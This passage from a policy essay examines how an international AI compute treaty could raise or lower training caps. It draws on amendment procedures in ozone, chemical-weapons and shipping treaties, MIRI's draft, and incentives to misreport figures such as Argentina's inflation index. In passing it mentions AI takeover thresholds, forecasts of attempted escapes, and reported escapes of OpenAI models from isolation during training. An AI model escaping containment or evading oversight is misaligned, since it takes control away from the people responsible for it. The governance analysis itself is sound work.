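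Its other doubts mostly concern the assessors. Competent assessors would have to exist, companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. METR has already produced a risk report with information from several companies, but the report contains no numerical estimates. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has occurred. If they wait until a billion people are dead, it will be too late to act. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, is harder to define.

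A false pass might go unnoticed. A company whose true risk of disaster was 5% a month would still have a 54% chance of getting through a year without one. The parties could partly address this by asking the assessors to forecast smaller events too, such as the number of attempted escapes in the next quarter, and giving less weight to assessors who forecast these badly. Bad forecasts of small events would be a reason to doubt an assessor's forecast of a takeover, though good ones wouldn't guarantee that it was right.

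### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise by an AI company to make further development depend on safety. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace.

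The argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't stop the others from training dangerous models. The objection is that companies are most tempted to take risks in a close race, so a pledge that lapses then offers little protection when people most need it. The models didn't have to become any safer for the condition to disappear. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge also had no say in the change, because the company could rewrite its own policy.

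InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Both companies seem willing to accept short delays, but their behaviour gives little reason to expect a long one without assurance about their rivals.

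A treaty could provide that assurance by binding all the developers at once, but it would still face the same pressure from states outside it. The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China sped up, which may be necessary but has nothing to do with safety. A drafter should put such cases under an escalator clause with its own trigger and ceiling. If the parties instead raised the cap under the safety clause because a rival was catching up, they would weaken the standard of evidence for every later decision.

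### Whether a raise needs more proof than a cut

If somebody trains a dangerous model while a cap is too high, lowering the cap again doesn't get rid of the model. This is the main reason to demand more proof for raising a cap than for lowering one, but what the parties would learn by waiting also matters.

Let *p* be the chance that the newly permitted models are dangerous, and *L* the harm they would then cause. Let *d* be the chance that another year of research would reveal the danger in time, and *b* the benefit of having the models a year earlier. Waiting for a year is worthwhile, roughly, if

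*p* × *d* × *L* > *b*

Suppose raising a cap has a 1% chance of causing harm 1,000 times as large as the yearly benefit. If a year of research has a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists, waiting avoids expected harm equal to five times the benefit lost. If the research has only a 5% chance, the expected harm avoided is half the benefit lost, so the delay isn't worth it. Raising the cap would still be unsafe, since the expected harm equals ten years of benefits. The parties would have to choose between raising the cap on the evidence they had and keeping it indefinitely.

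The argument for a higher standard holds as long as research is making progress on the danger in question. It is weaker if the parties set the standard but fund no work towards meeting it.

The argument also depends on how freely a new model can spread. The parties could permit a single run above the cap in a jointly guarded data centre, with no outside access, and decide on wider use after testing the model. That run could reasonably require weaker evidence than raising everybody's cap. OpenAI takes a similar approach. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment as models gain access to the world. The escapes at OpenAI in July and September show that isolation can fail, so even the single run would need strong evidence of containment.

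If a cap is easier to lower than to raise, it would drift downwards even when the danger hasn't changed, because every false alarm would lower it and the parties would rarely manage to raise it again. Temporary cuts prevent this if they expire automatically, without the parties having to meet the higher standard of proof for raising a cap.

### The cost of a cap that never rises

The benefits lost under a cap could be large. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman list scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks among the reasons to keep building more capable AI. They have an obvious commercial interest, but Miotti, who has no such interest, also acknowledges in the draft's preamble that advanced AI could benefit humanity once people can develop and govern it safely. A cap that delayed a cure for ten years would also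 harm the people it could have saved, although nobody could identify them.

A cap may also lose support if the conditions for raising it can't be met. If the treaty required aviation's standard of proof, no laboratory could meet it with current methods, and governments would have little reason to fund the attempt. They might lobby for a vaguer standard or leave the treaty. The naval treaties are a partial parallel, since they gave Japan no route to the equal tonnage it wanted, and Japan left. Plan A avoids this problem by allowing growth on a timetable, but a timetable can raise the cap before the evidence justifies it.

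The parties could keep the standard for raising a cap high while making clear how to meet it. The treaty could require the responsible body, whenever it refuses a raise, to publish which part of the evidence failed and what result would satisfy it next time. The treaty could also reserve part of each party's contribution for work toward that result. These measures would expose a standard that nobody could meet and make it harder for a party to block a raise by inventing a new objection each year.

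Small raises would also help, because inspectors would extrapolate from models only slightly weaker than the ones they had to judge. At *g* = 3, for example, a doubling of effective compute equals about seven and a half months of ordinary efficiency gains. If the index cuts the cap threefold each year and the parties approve one doubling, the cap still falls by a third in FLOP while the permitted effective compute doubles.

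## Choosing who may change the number

Before anyone can raise or cut a cap, the parties have to agree who decides, by what vote, and how soon the decision binds everybody. Governments haven't tested an answer in a compute treaty, but they have been changing the numbers and lists in other treaties for decades. Three of those treaties are especially useful here: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer; the Chemical Weapons Convention; and MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, administers MARPOL.

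The slowest route is an amendment that each government ratifies at home. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to add HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. The amendment took effect in 2019, but only for countries that had ratified it, and the United States did not do so until 2022. The other routes need no new ratification. The table ranks them by speed, from the proposal to the day the change takes effect if nothing goes wrong.

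| Route | Example | Votes needed | Time | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | Kigali Amendment | Adoption by the parties, then ratification country by country | Years | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Tacit acceptance | MARPOL | Two-thirds of those voting, then too few objections to block | At least 22 months | Yes, by objecting formally |
| Simplified change to an annex | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XV | A council recommendation and no objection, or a vote of all parties | About 14 months | No |
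| Adjustment by majority | Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | Consensus or, failing that, two-thirds | 12 to 14 months | No |
| Emergency decision by an official | MIRI's draft | None at first | Immediate, for 30 days | No, but a council member can refuse to extend it |

Tacit acceptance, which lawyers often present as the fast route, is faster than ratification, but at the IMO it takes longer than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

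If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 3.6-fold in 14 months and 7.5-fold in 22 months. Any route that involves all the parties is therefore too slow for setting each new cap. A formula or an official would have to set the caps, and the parties could use the slower routes to change the formula, the tests behind it, or the definition of a FLOP.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

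Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and a government that objects can only comply or leave the treaty. According to the text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the change takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, unless the parties choose another date.

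The changes can be tiny. In December 1995 the parties tightened the limit on HCFCs, a temporary substitute for the worst ozone-depleting chemicals. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces the words "three point one" with "two point eight", the percentage used to calculate each country's allowance. The change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

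The first adjustments took about as long. The parties adopted them in London on 29 June 1990, and they entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same meeting adopted an amendment that brought new chemicals under the treaty. The amendment needed ratification, so it took effect only in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

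The adjustment procedure is quick because it only changes how strict the limits are on chemicals the parties agreed to restrict when they joined. In a compute treaty, the same procedure could change the cap or the reporting threshold, but it could not add a limit on the compute used to run models, even if the treaty turned out to need one.

The voting rule has changed once. At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a lot of influence. According to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the London amendment replaced this test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries and one among the rest. If 110 developing countries and 40 others voted, the 110 would make up more than two-thirds of the total, but an adjustment would still need the votes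 of at least 21 of the other 40.

Both tests would work differently for compute. If the treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone, since it is thought to have more than half of the world's AI compute. Countries could also gain votes by buying chips, which is a poor incentive in a treaty meant to restrain training. If the treaty required separate majorities, the drafter might put the states that train the most advanced models in one group. That group would currently have two members, and a majority would need both, so each would have a veto.

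In practice, the parties have made their adjustments by consensus. The option to vote may have helped them agree, but they have never had to use it, so the voting rule is weak evidence that a powerful state would accept being outvoted.

### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons list

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a hard way to change the treaty and an easier one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, with none voting against, and then ratification by every party that voted for it. Changes to the annexes can follow the easier procedure if they concern only administrative or technical matters. The annexes include the schedules, which list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check.

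For such a change, the head of the organisation that runs the convention has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The organisation's Executive Council, a body of 41 governments, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the parties are told. That adds up to 420 days, or about 14 months. If even one party objects, the question goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

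The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals to the schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and the schedules did not list it. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these chemicals. The Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Britain blamed Russia for the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. Russia had a competing proposal and objected within the 90 days.

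In November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, including a revised version of Russia's, which added chemicals Russia had proposed to the list. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without Russia's objection, the first proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so Russia delayed it by about eight months but couldn't stop it.

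This is encouraging because the parties agreed on the change even though, if Britain was right, one of them had prompted it by attempting a murder. But the change did less than changing a compute cap would. The convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules listed it, so listing the Novichoks only changed what governments had to declare and what inspectors could check. In a compute treaty, the cap is the prohibition, so a government could easily argue that changing it is not a "technical" matter and needs a full amendment. Drafters who want to use the simplified route should explicitly list the cap among the things it covers.

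The definition of a FLOP seems a better fit. Changing it from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic is a technical matter, and 14 months would have been fast, since American officials kept using MTOPS for about a decade after experts had rejected it.

### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

Under tacit acceptance, a treaty party that doesn't object to an amendment is counted as accepting it. MARPOL's parties first adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. They then have at least ten months to object, according to the IMO. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors have half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for all parties except those that formally objected. The EU uses a similar procedure for its own AI threshold, which the European Commission can change unless the Parliament or the Council blocks the change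 within a few months.

MARPOL also allows explicit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the tonnage, formally accept it. Silence counts as acceptance under the tacit procedure but not under the explicit one. MARPOL's annex on air pollution has 108 parties. Suppose that 68 of them accept an amendment and the other 40 never reply. The amendment would take effect under tacit acceptance because nobody objected, but under explicit acceptance it would fall four short of the 72 parties it needs. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* notes that, according to the IMO's website, most amendments adopted by explicit acceptance never entered into force.

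The tonnage test gives a few governments great influence. ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026) cites an estimate that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for 46.5% of the world's tonnage. The estimate uses a different measure of ship size from the treaty's, but on these figures the three would need little help to block an amendment. Companies based elsewhere own much of this fleet and register their ships in these three countries. A compute treaty with a similar test would need to specify whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the American share or the host country's.

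The opt-out would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. In shipping, vessels from a country that objects to a stricter rule still visit other countries' ports, where inspectors can examine them. An AI developer can complete a training run at home, without giving other countries a similar chance to inspect it. If one major AI power could opt out of a lower cap, its developers could keep training at the old level, and other powers would soon want to opt out too.

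### The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework

For about fifty years, IMO members used tacit acceptance for MARPOL amendments without much argument, until the United States challenged it in October 2025 in a dispute over the Net-Zero Framework. The framework would make ships use steadily cleaner fuels and charge those that exceeded the limits. A majority had approved the draft in April, at a meeting the United States did not attend, and an extraordinary session in October was supposed to adopt it.

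Two days before the expected vote, the US asked for a switch to explicit acceptance. It called tacit acceptance a way for supporters to "stifle debate". Most governments that spoke, including Brazil, India and the EU states, wanted to keep tacit acceptance, the usual procedure. China had supported the framework the day before but seemed to favour explicit acceptance, Lloyd's List reported. So the two governments whose consent a compute treaty needs most both apparently preferred the slower procedure.

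The request threatened the framework's substance as well as its timing. The draft contained fixed dates, with the first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028, because its drafters had expected it to enter into force 16 months after adoption. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, explains that under explicit acceptance, the dates for some requirements could have passed before the rules became binding. A compute treaty can avoid this by calculating the cap from the day the parties chose the starting number, as the formula requires, but making it binding only on entry into force.

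The members never voted on which procedure to use, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Postponing the decision needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have needed two-thirds. BIMCO took some comfort from the lack of a vote on the procedure, because it meant that no precedent had been set against tacit acceptance.

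The adjournment also delayed stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, an unrelated change that hardly anyone opposed. The same session had been due to adopt them, but the members did so only in May 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. A compute treaty should keep routine changes to the cap out of larger packages so that they aren't delayed in the same way.

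The framework made little progress in 2026. In March the United States asked the IMO to stop considering it altogether, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the spring meeting, 59 countries supported the existing text as a basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, by a University College London count reported in another Ship & Bunker article, *MEPC 84*. The supporters made up about 54% of those 110 countries, well short of two-thirds.

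When the committee met again on 30 November, it had no time left for a vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that the regular meeting had taken over the day reserved for the adjourned session. Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments fell outside the air pollution annex. Shah's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had also warned major flag states that backing the original proposal could cost them billions of dollars.

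The committee ended by approving a weaker text as the basis for negotiations. This text reopens the emissions targets for 2028 to 2035 without proposing new numbers, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The original text technically remains available, as Schuler noted during the meeting in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), but few expect the members to adopt it unchanged.

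Talks resume in April 2027. Substantive changes must circulate for six months before members can adopt them, the IMO's secretary-general said in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Tacit acceptance takes another 16 months, so the changes could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, which matches the new date delegates are discussing.

Tacit acceptance worked for the Atlantic limits in the same year, so it would be too strong to conclude that the procedure has failed. The framework was a much larger change than the procedure usually handles, with new costs and a new fund, and its opponents could plausibly say that they had never agreed to let a vote in London impose a change like that. The episode suggests that governments accept delegated changes that are small and expected. They would probably accept a yearly cut by a known formula, but they might not accept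 a 150-fold correction after someone discovered that the formula was wrong.

The votes also show how adjourning a meeting can remove a deadline. A simple majority adjourned the session, which left the old rules in place and gave the framework's opponents what they wanted without their having to defeat it. A compute treaty could guard against this by specifying what happens to the cap if a meeting ends without a decision.

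### MIRI's thirty-day power

MIRI's draft uses the fastest route. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and the boundaries of banned research. After thirty days, a change needs the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China, its first members, each have a veto.

There seems to be no close precedent for MIRI's official, who could change what is legal in every member country overnight. The Director-General of the World Health Organization can issue emergency recommendations on disease outbreaks, which lapse after three months unless renewed, but governments don't have to follow them. Scher and colleagues want the official to be able to act this quickly, and argue that limiting the number of parties needed to modify the agreement keeps it flexible.

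The rule for what happens after thirty days matters more. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third, so the Director-General lowers the cap to 3.3 × 10^23. If either government withholds its approval, the cap returns to 10^24 on the thirty-first day, and developers can then legally train models equal to those that would have needed 3 × 10^24 before. A government that wants the looser limit doesn't have to persuade anyone or give a reason. The draft's general rule has the same effect, because the council adopts proposals only by consensus, which makes the older number the default when the parties can't agree.

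Reverting to the old number for a compute cap favours whichever side wants more capable models, because the same cap permits more capable models each year. Reverting would be nearly neutral for a limit on warships.

Another part of the draft partly offsets this. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing every training run above 10^22 FLOP, so either country can block one. If China wanted a cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the United States didn't, China could get roughly the same result by refusing each larger run. The United States could retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, including harmless ones. Each side can therefore enforce a lower cap without the council, but the two countries would end up disputing individual runs instead of following a general rule. Neither can use refusals to limit runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, and both governments must agree to lower that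 threshold permanently.

The technical body may authorise particular kinds of training above the cap, such as for medical technology, if the Director-General considers them safe. These exceptions are subject to a veto, but no clause makes them expire after thirty days. Read literally, the agreement makes a general cut lapse unless both governments support it, but lets an exception stand until one of them vetoes it. This is odd because the people who wrote the agreement worry mostly about caps that are too loose. A drafter could fix it by giving exceptions an expiry date too.

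The emergency power has three other gaps:

- The article doesn't limit it to cuts. A Director-General might raise the cap because a state outside the agreement was racing ahead, and call inaction a security risk. At MIRI's figures, about 780 H100s could complete a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days, and going back to the old cap would not undo that run.
- Nothing in the article prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day. Repeated often enough, a temporary power would become permanent and the council's approval would mean little.
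- Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but an emergency change "remain[s] in effect for thirty days". The draft doesn't make clear whether a member can end it on the second day.

Limiting the power to cuts, with one renewal and no veto during the first thirty days, would settle all three. The renewal would also give the laboratory time to repeat its tests.

Much would still depend on who holds the office. The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. If recall requires consensus like other council decisions, one government could protect a Director-General whom the other distrusted. But both governments would have to agree to a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would be wary of offending either.

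### A cap that falls unless members stop it

The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap falls on a set date by the amount the index requires unless the council decides by consensus to stop the cut. The table compares the two rules for the same proposed cut, from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Who wants the cut | Cap if a cut needs approval | Cap if stopping a cut needs approval |
|---|---|---|
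| Both governments | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Only one | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Neither | 10^24 | 10^24 |

The rules lead to different results only when the governments disagree. Each rule still allows a veto, but under a falling default the veto belongs to the government that wants a stricter limit.

The original text of the Montreal Protocol, for example, limited each party to half of its 1986 consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from the middle of 1998. The provision, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), applied "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. Opponents of the cut would have needed a very large coalition to stop it, while its supporters did not have to act. The default was never tested, because by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase the chemicals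 out completely.

Substitutes for these chemicals turned out to be available and affordable, which must have made a falling limit easier to accept. Nobody knows of a substitute for large training runs, so a developer that could no longer train a model legally might have nothing comparable to sell.

A good argument against a falling default is that the measurement may be wrong. One government could then insist on a cut that the other has sound reasons to reject, and the cap would keep shrinking by mistake. This would do less harm than a cap stuck too high, because a cap that is too tight becomes right again as efficiency improves. But a government that lost several such disputes might come to see the treaty as a trap. The limits on the size of each step and the floor under the schedule would help, and so would a right to suspend a single cut for, say, 90 days while the laboratory checked the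 result. After 90 days the cut would go ahead unless both governments had agreed to cancel it. How the choice of default would change the bargaining between them is a separate and difficult question.

Raises should keep the ordinary default, under which nothing happens without approval, as long as the treaty sets out what evidence would justify one.

### What Washington and Beijing can delegate

A change that binds a country under international law doesn't automatically bind its companies. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate can also consent to a procedure for later changes, as it did for the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention. When it approved the weapons convention in 1997, it required the president to submit any amendment for its consent, but asked only for notice and a report when someone proposed adding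 a chemical to the schedules. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol did need the Senate's consent, which came only in September 2022, almost six years after the meeting that adopted it.

The courts have been more cautious. In *NRDC v. EPA*, decided in 2006, an environmental group challenged an Environmental Protection Agency rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions for critical uses, and its parties had adopted decisions on how much each country could produce and how it should account for existing stocks. The group argued that the rule allowed more than those decisions did. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the decisions were political commitments between governments and not law that an American court could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised serious constitutional doubts about letting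 an international body legislate for Americans.

The court did not decide whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional, because it read the treaty and the statute in a way that avoided the question. The case also concerned decisions about exemptions, not adjustments under Article 2(9). Still, a new cap announced by MIRI's technical body would face the same objection. A company could argue that it had to obey only Congress and American agencies, and the United States might then break the treaty while its courts could do nothing to stop it.

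Congress had already avoided this problem for the phase-out schedule. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster one. The international decision triggers a duty under an American statute, so companies have to obey an American rule. The clause can only make limits stricter. A statute for a compute treaty could do the same, so that cuts to the cap automatically become domestic law but raises need a new domestic decision.

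Speed would remain a problem, because American agencies normally have to publish a rule at least thirty days before it takes effect, and usually ask for public comments before that. Under this procedure, a thirty-day emergency cut would expire by the time companies had to obey it. An agency can skip these steps if it shows good cause, but a company could challenge that in court. It would be safer for the original statute to require companies to follow an emergency cap as soon as the government announces it, though the courts might still object.

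American law also forbids the executive branch from limiting the country's armaments in a "militarily significant" way except through a treaty or a statute. It is unsettled whether training compute for the armed forces counts as an armament, but the question would become urgent if a cap had no military exception.

China's procedure has fewer public obstacles. The State Council, its cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so ratification can be quick once the leadership has decided. A 1990 treaty law generally requires amendments to follow the same procedure as the original agreement. It is less clear how that would apply to a cap that changed by formula, with no new text to approve. China and the United States have both accepted delegated changes in all three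 of the older treaties, so neither can claim that its legal system rules them out.

A Chinese company would be unlikely to defeat a new cap in court, as an American one might. But outsiders would find it harder to see whether and when Beijing had turned the change into a binding domestic rule. A compute treaty could require each government to send the others the text of its rule within, say, ten days of every change. Inspectors would then at least know which cap a company had been told to obey.

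## Protecting the trigger variables from misreporting

Most of the figures that would change a compute cap come from the companies and governments it limits. A developer that knows how this year's report will affect next year's cap has a reason to distort the report, or to change what it does so that an accurate report leads to a cap it prefers.

### Why good results are worth hiding

The ratchet effect is the incentive to hide good performance when it would lead to a stricter target. Economists first noticed it in Soviet planning. As Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, if a factory met or exceeded its target, the planners raised its later targets, which gave the manager less reason to make an effort. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called using current performance to set later targets an almost universal feature of economic planning,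 and modelled how an enterprise weighs a higher reward now against harder targets later.

Suppose a developer finds a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. This year's cap is 10^24 FLOP, and next year's depends on the efficiency gain that a joint laboratory measures in the training recipes the parties deposit. If the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, the method adds $100 million to the developer's profit this year and $200 million next year. If the developer deposits the recipe, next year's cap falls to a third of this year's, and the developer loses the extra $200 million.

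| Choice | Next year's cap | Extra profit this year | Extra profit next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the method and deposit it | 3.3 × 10^23 | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Hold the method back for a year | 10^24 | None | $200 million | $200 million |
| Use the method and hide it | 10^24 | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million, less any penalty |

A Soviet manager mostly had to hold back production, because the planners could count the factory's output. But an AI developer may be able to use the method without disclosing it, since a finished model doesn't show how it was made.

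Weitzman assumed that the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption as unrealistic. In the two-period model in the paper's 1983 version, the planner doesn't know whether a firm is productive. A productive firm can imitate an unproductive one, giving up some profit now to get easier terms later. It does so if the lost profit is small, reveals itself if the loss is large, and chooses at random in between. The planner can make imitation more expensive by paying a bigger bonus for first-period output.

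An indexed cap commits the parties to a formula, as in Weitzman's version. Developers still have an incentive to hide gains, because disclosing one lowers the cap under the formula. But they don't also have to worry that a council will tighten the rule after every good result. Freixas and colleagues found that a planner always does better by committing, but they doubted that many planners could, partly because a successor may not feel bound by the promise. A newly elected government might not feel bound either.

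The strength of the effect under a treaty is hard to predict. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance, but managers then considered them less difficult, whereas the theory predicts they would consider them more difficult. The result was clearer where long-term commitments were more credible. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments on pay and output, but competition nearly eliminated them.

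Competition might similarly encourage AI companies to reveal their gains, since they have to impress customers and investors, but this incentive doesn't apply to a government's classified programme.

### Who gains from a false figure

The parties won't all want to bend a figure in the same direction:

| Variable | Who benefits if it looks higher | Who benefits if it looks lower |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | A government that wants a stricter cap | Developers at the cap, especially those with older methods |
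| FLOP used in a run | A developer hiding a better method | A developer that has exceeded the cap |
| Capability scores | A company looking for customers | A company whose limits tighten as its models improve |
| Safety results | A developer asking for a higher cap | A rival that wants the cap to stay where it is |

A leader and a follower have different interests in the efficiency figure. Suppose only the leader has the method that triples efficiency. At a cap of 10^24, the leader's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 and the follower's is 10^24. If the leader discloses the gain and the cap falls to a third, the leader's effective compute drops to 10^24 and the follower's to 3.3 × 10^23. The leader is still ahead by the same factor, but the follower can no longer legally repeat the run it did last year. A leader that cares mainly about its lead therefore loses little by disclosing the gain, and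 might even exaggerate it. The follower wants the figure to be low, regardless of who discovered the method.

A developer could have reason to misstate its FLOP count in either direction. If inspectors compare models' scores with their declared compute, a developer hiding a more efficient training method would want to overstate its compute. It could train a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and declare 9 × 10^23. The run would still look legal, and the record would not show the threefold efficiency gain. Inspectors who only look for runs above the cap would miss this.

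A company has to get a false figure past its own government, which may want to know the truth, but a government that wants the looser cap can help the company or produce the false figure itself. Governments can also misreport what others have done. Japan's secrecy about its battleships left the other naval powers to act on suspicion. Similarly, a party looking for an excuse to use an escalator clause could exaggerate a suspicion about a foreign training run.

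### Argentina's inflation index

Argentina's government had issued inflation-linked bonds and also controlled the index that determined what it owed on them. In January 2007 it took over the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. In the following years, official inflation was often less than half of private estimates, so Argentina paid less interest on the bonds, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

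Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, measured the gap with a program that copied prices from supermarket websites every day. Between October 2007 and March 2011, prices at Argentina's largest supermarket chain rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index for similar goods rose by 8.38%. For every 100 pesos borrowed at the start of that period through a bond whose principal followed prices, the government would have owed about 135 pesos at the end under the official index and more than 200 under the online one.

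One supermarket's website may not represent a country, so Cavallo used the same approach in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the results came close to the official figures. Even in Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, it gave annual inflation of 27.43%, against an official 29.38%. In Argentina, a smaller online shop, a set of price-controlled goods and a basket of 45 basic foods also all showed a large gap from the official figures. The official food index also did not show the jump in prices when farmers blocked the roads in March 2008.

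An index that rose at a third of the online rate closely matched the official one. Cavallo took this as a sign that officials were changing the total at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. An auditor who checked the prices might have found nothing wrong. For the same reason, observers of a joint AI laboratory should be able to recalculate the efficiency gain from the results of the individual runs.

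The government's other decisions also contradicted its official inflation figures. It raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, far more than those figures would have justified. Inspectors could look for similar contradictions in AI, such as a company that tells the treaty body it has made no improvement while advertising one to its customers.

Cavallo gives no total for what Argentina saved on its debt by misreporting inflation, and he doubts that the savings were the motive, since they were negligible next to the damage. He thinks the government probably wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, and then found it harder and harder to admit the lie. A treaty should make it easy to correct a false report early, because a party in that position may otherwise keep lying.

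Private economists and provincial governments had also noticed the gap. In February 2011 the government threatened several economists with fines and jail if they kept publishing their own figures, and most independent economists complied. It couldn't stop Cavallo's project, which collected its data remotely from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A new government suspended the official index in December 2015, according to Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016). Suspicion of the official figures has continued since the manipulation ended. In a new dispute over the index in 2026, five market sources told Reuters that an updated formula would probably have shown at least slightly higher inflation.

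### The securities linked to GDP

If a government understates inflation, its economy appears to grow faster, because real growth is growth after subtracting price increases. Cavallo roughly estimated that using online prices would have reduced Argentina's growth in early 2011 from the official 10% to 0.5%. Overstating growth may have cost Argentina money, because it had issued securities that paid out when its gross domestic product (GDP) grew fast enough.

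A treaty could deliberately use opposing incentives like these, so that a lie that helped a party under one rule would hurt it under another. Argentina partly escaped the conflict between its incentives by using a higher inflation figure in its GDP statistics, which the public rarely followed. To prevent this, the treaty's rules would have to use exactly the same figure.

The securities themselves led to a dispute that did not require proof of deliberate misreporting. Argentina issued them in 2005 and 2010 as part of a debt restructuring. They used real GDP "as published by INDEC" and paid out for a year only if both GDP and its growth exceeded a forecast in the contract. For 2013, the forecast implied growth of about 3.22%.

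INDEC was still measuring GDP in 1993 prices, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) believed this outdated method overstated GDP. In March 2014 INDEC switched to 2004 prices. Growth for 2013 came out at 2.93%, and the government decided it owed nothing. It had earlier budgeted for a payment using projections in the old prices.

The contract allowed for such a switch. It adjusted the forecast by a fraction calculated from each year's GDP in both old and new prices. But INDEC stopped publishing the old series after the third quarter of 2013, so 2012 was the last full year available in both.

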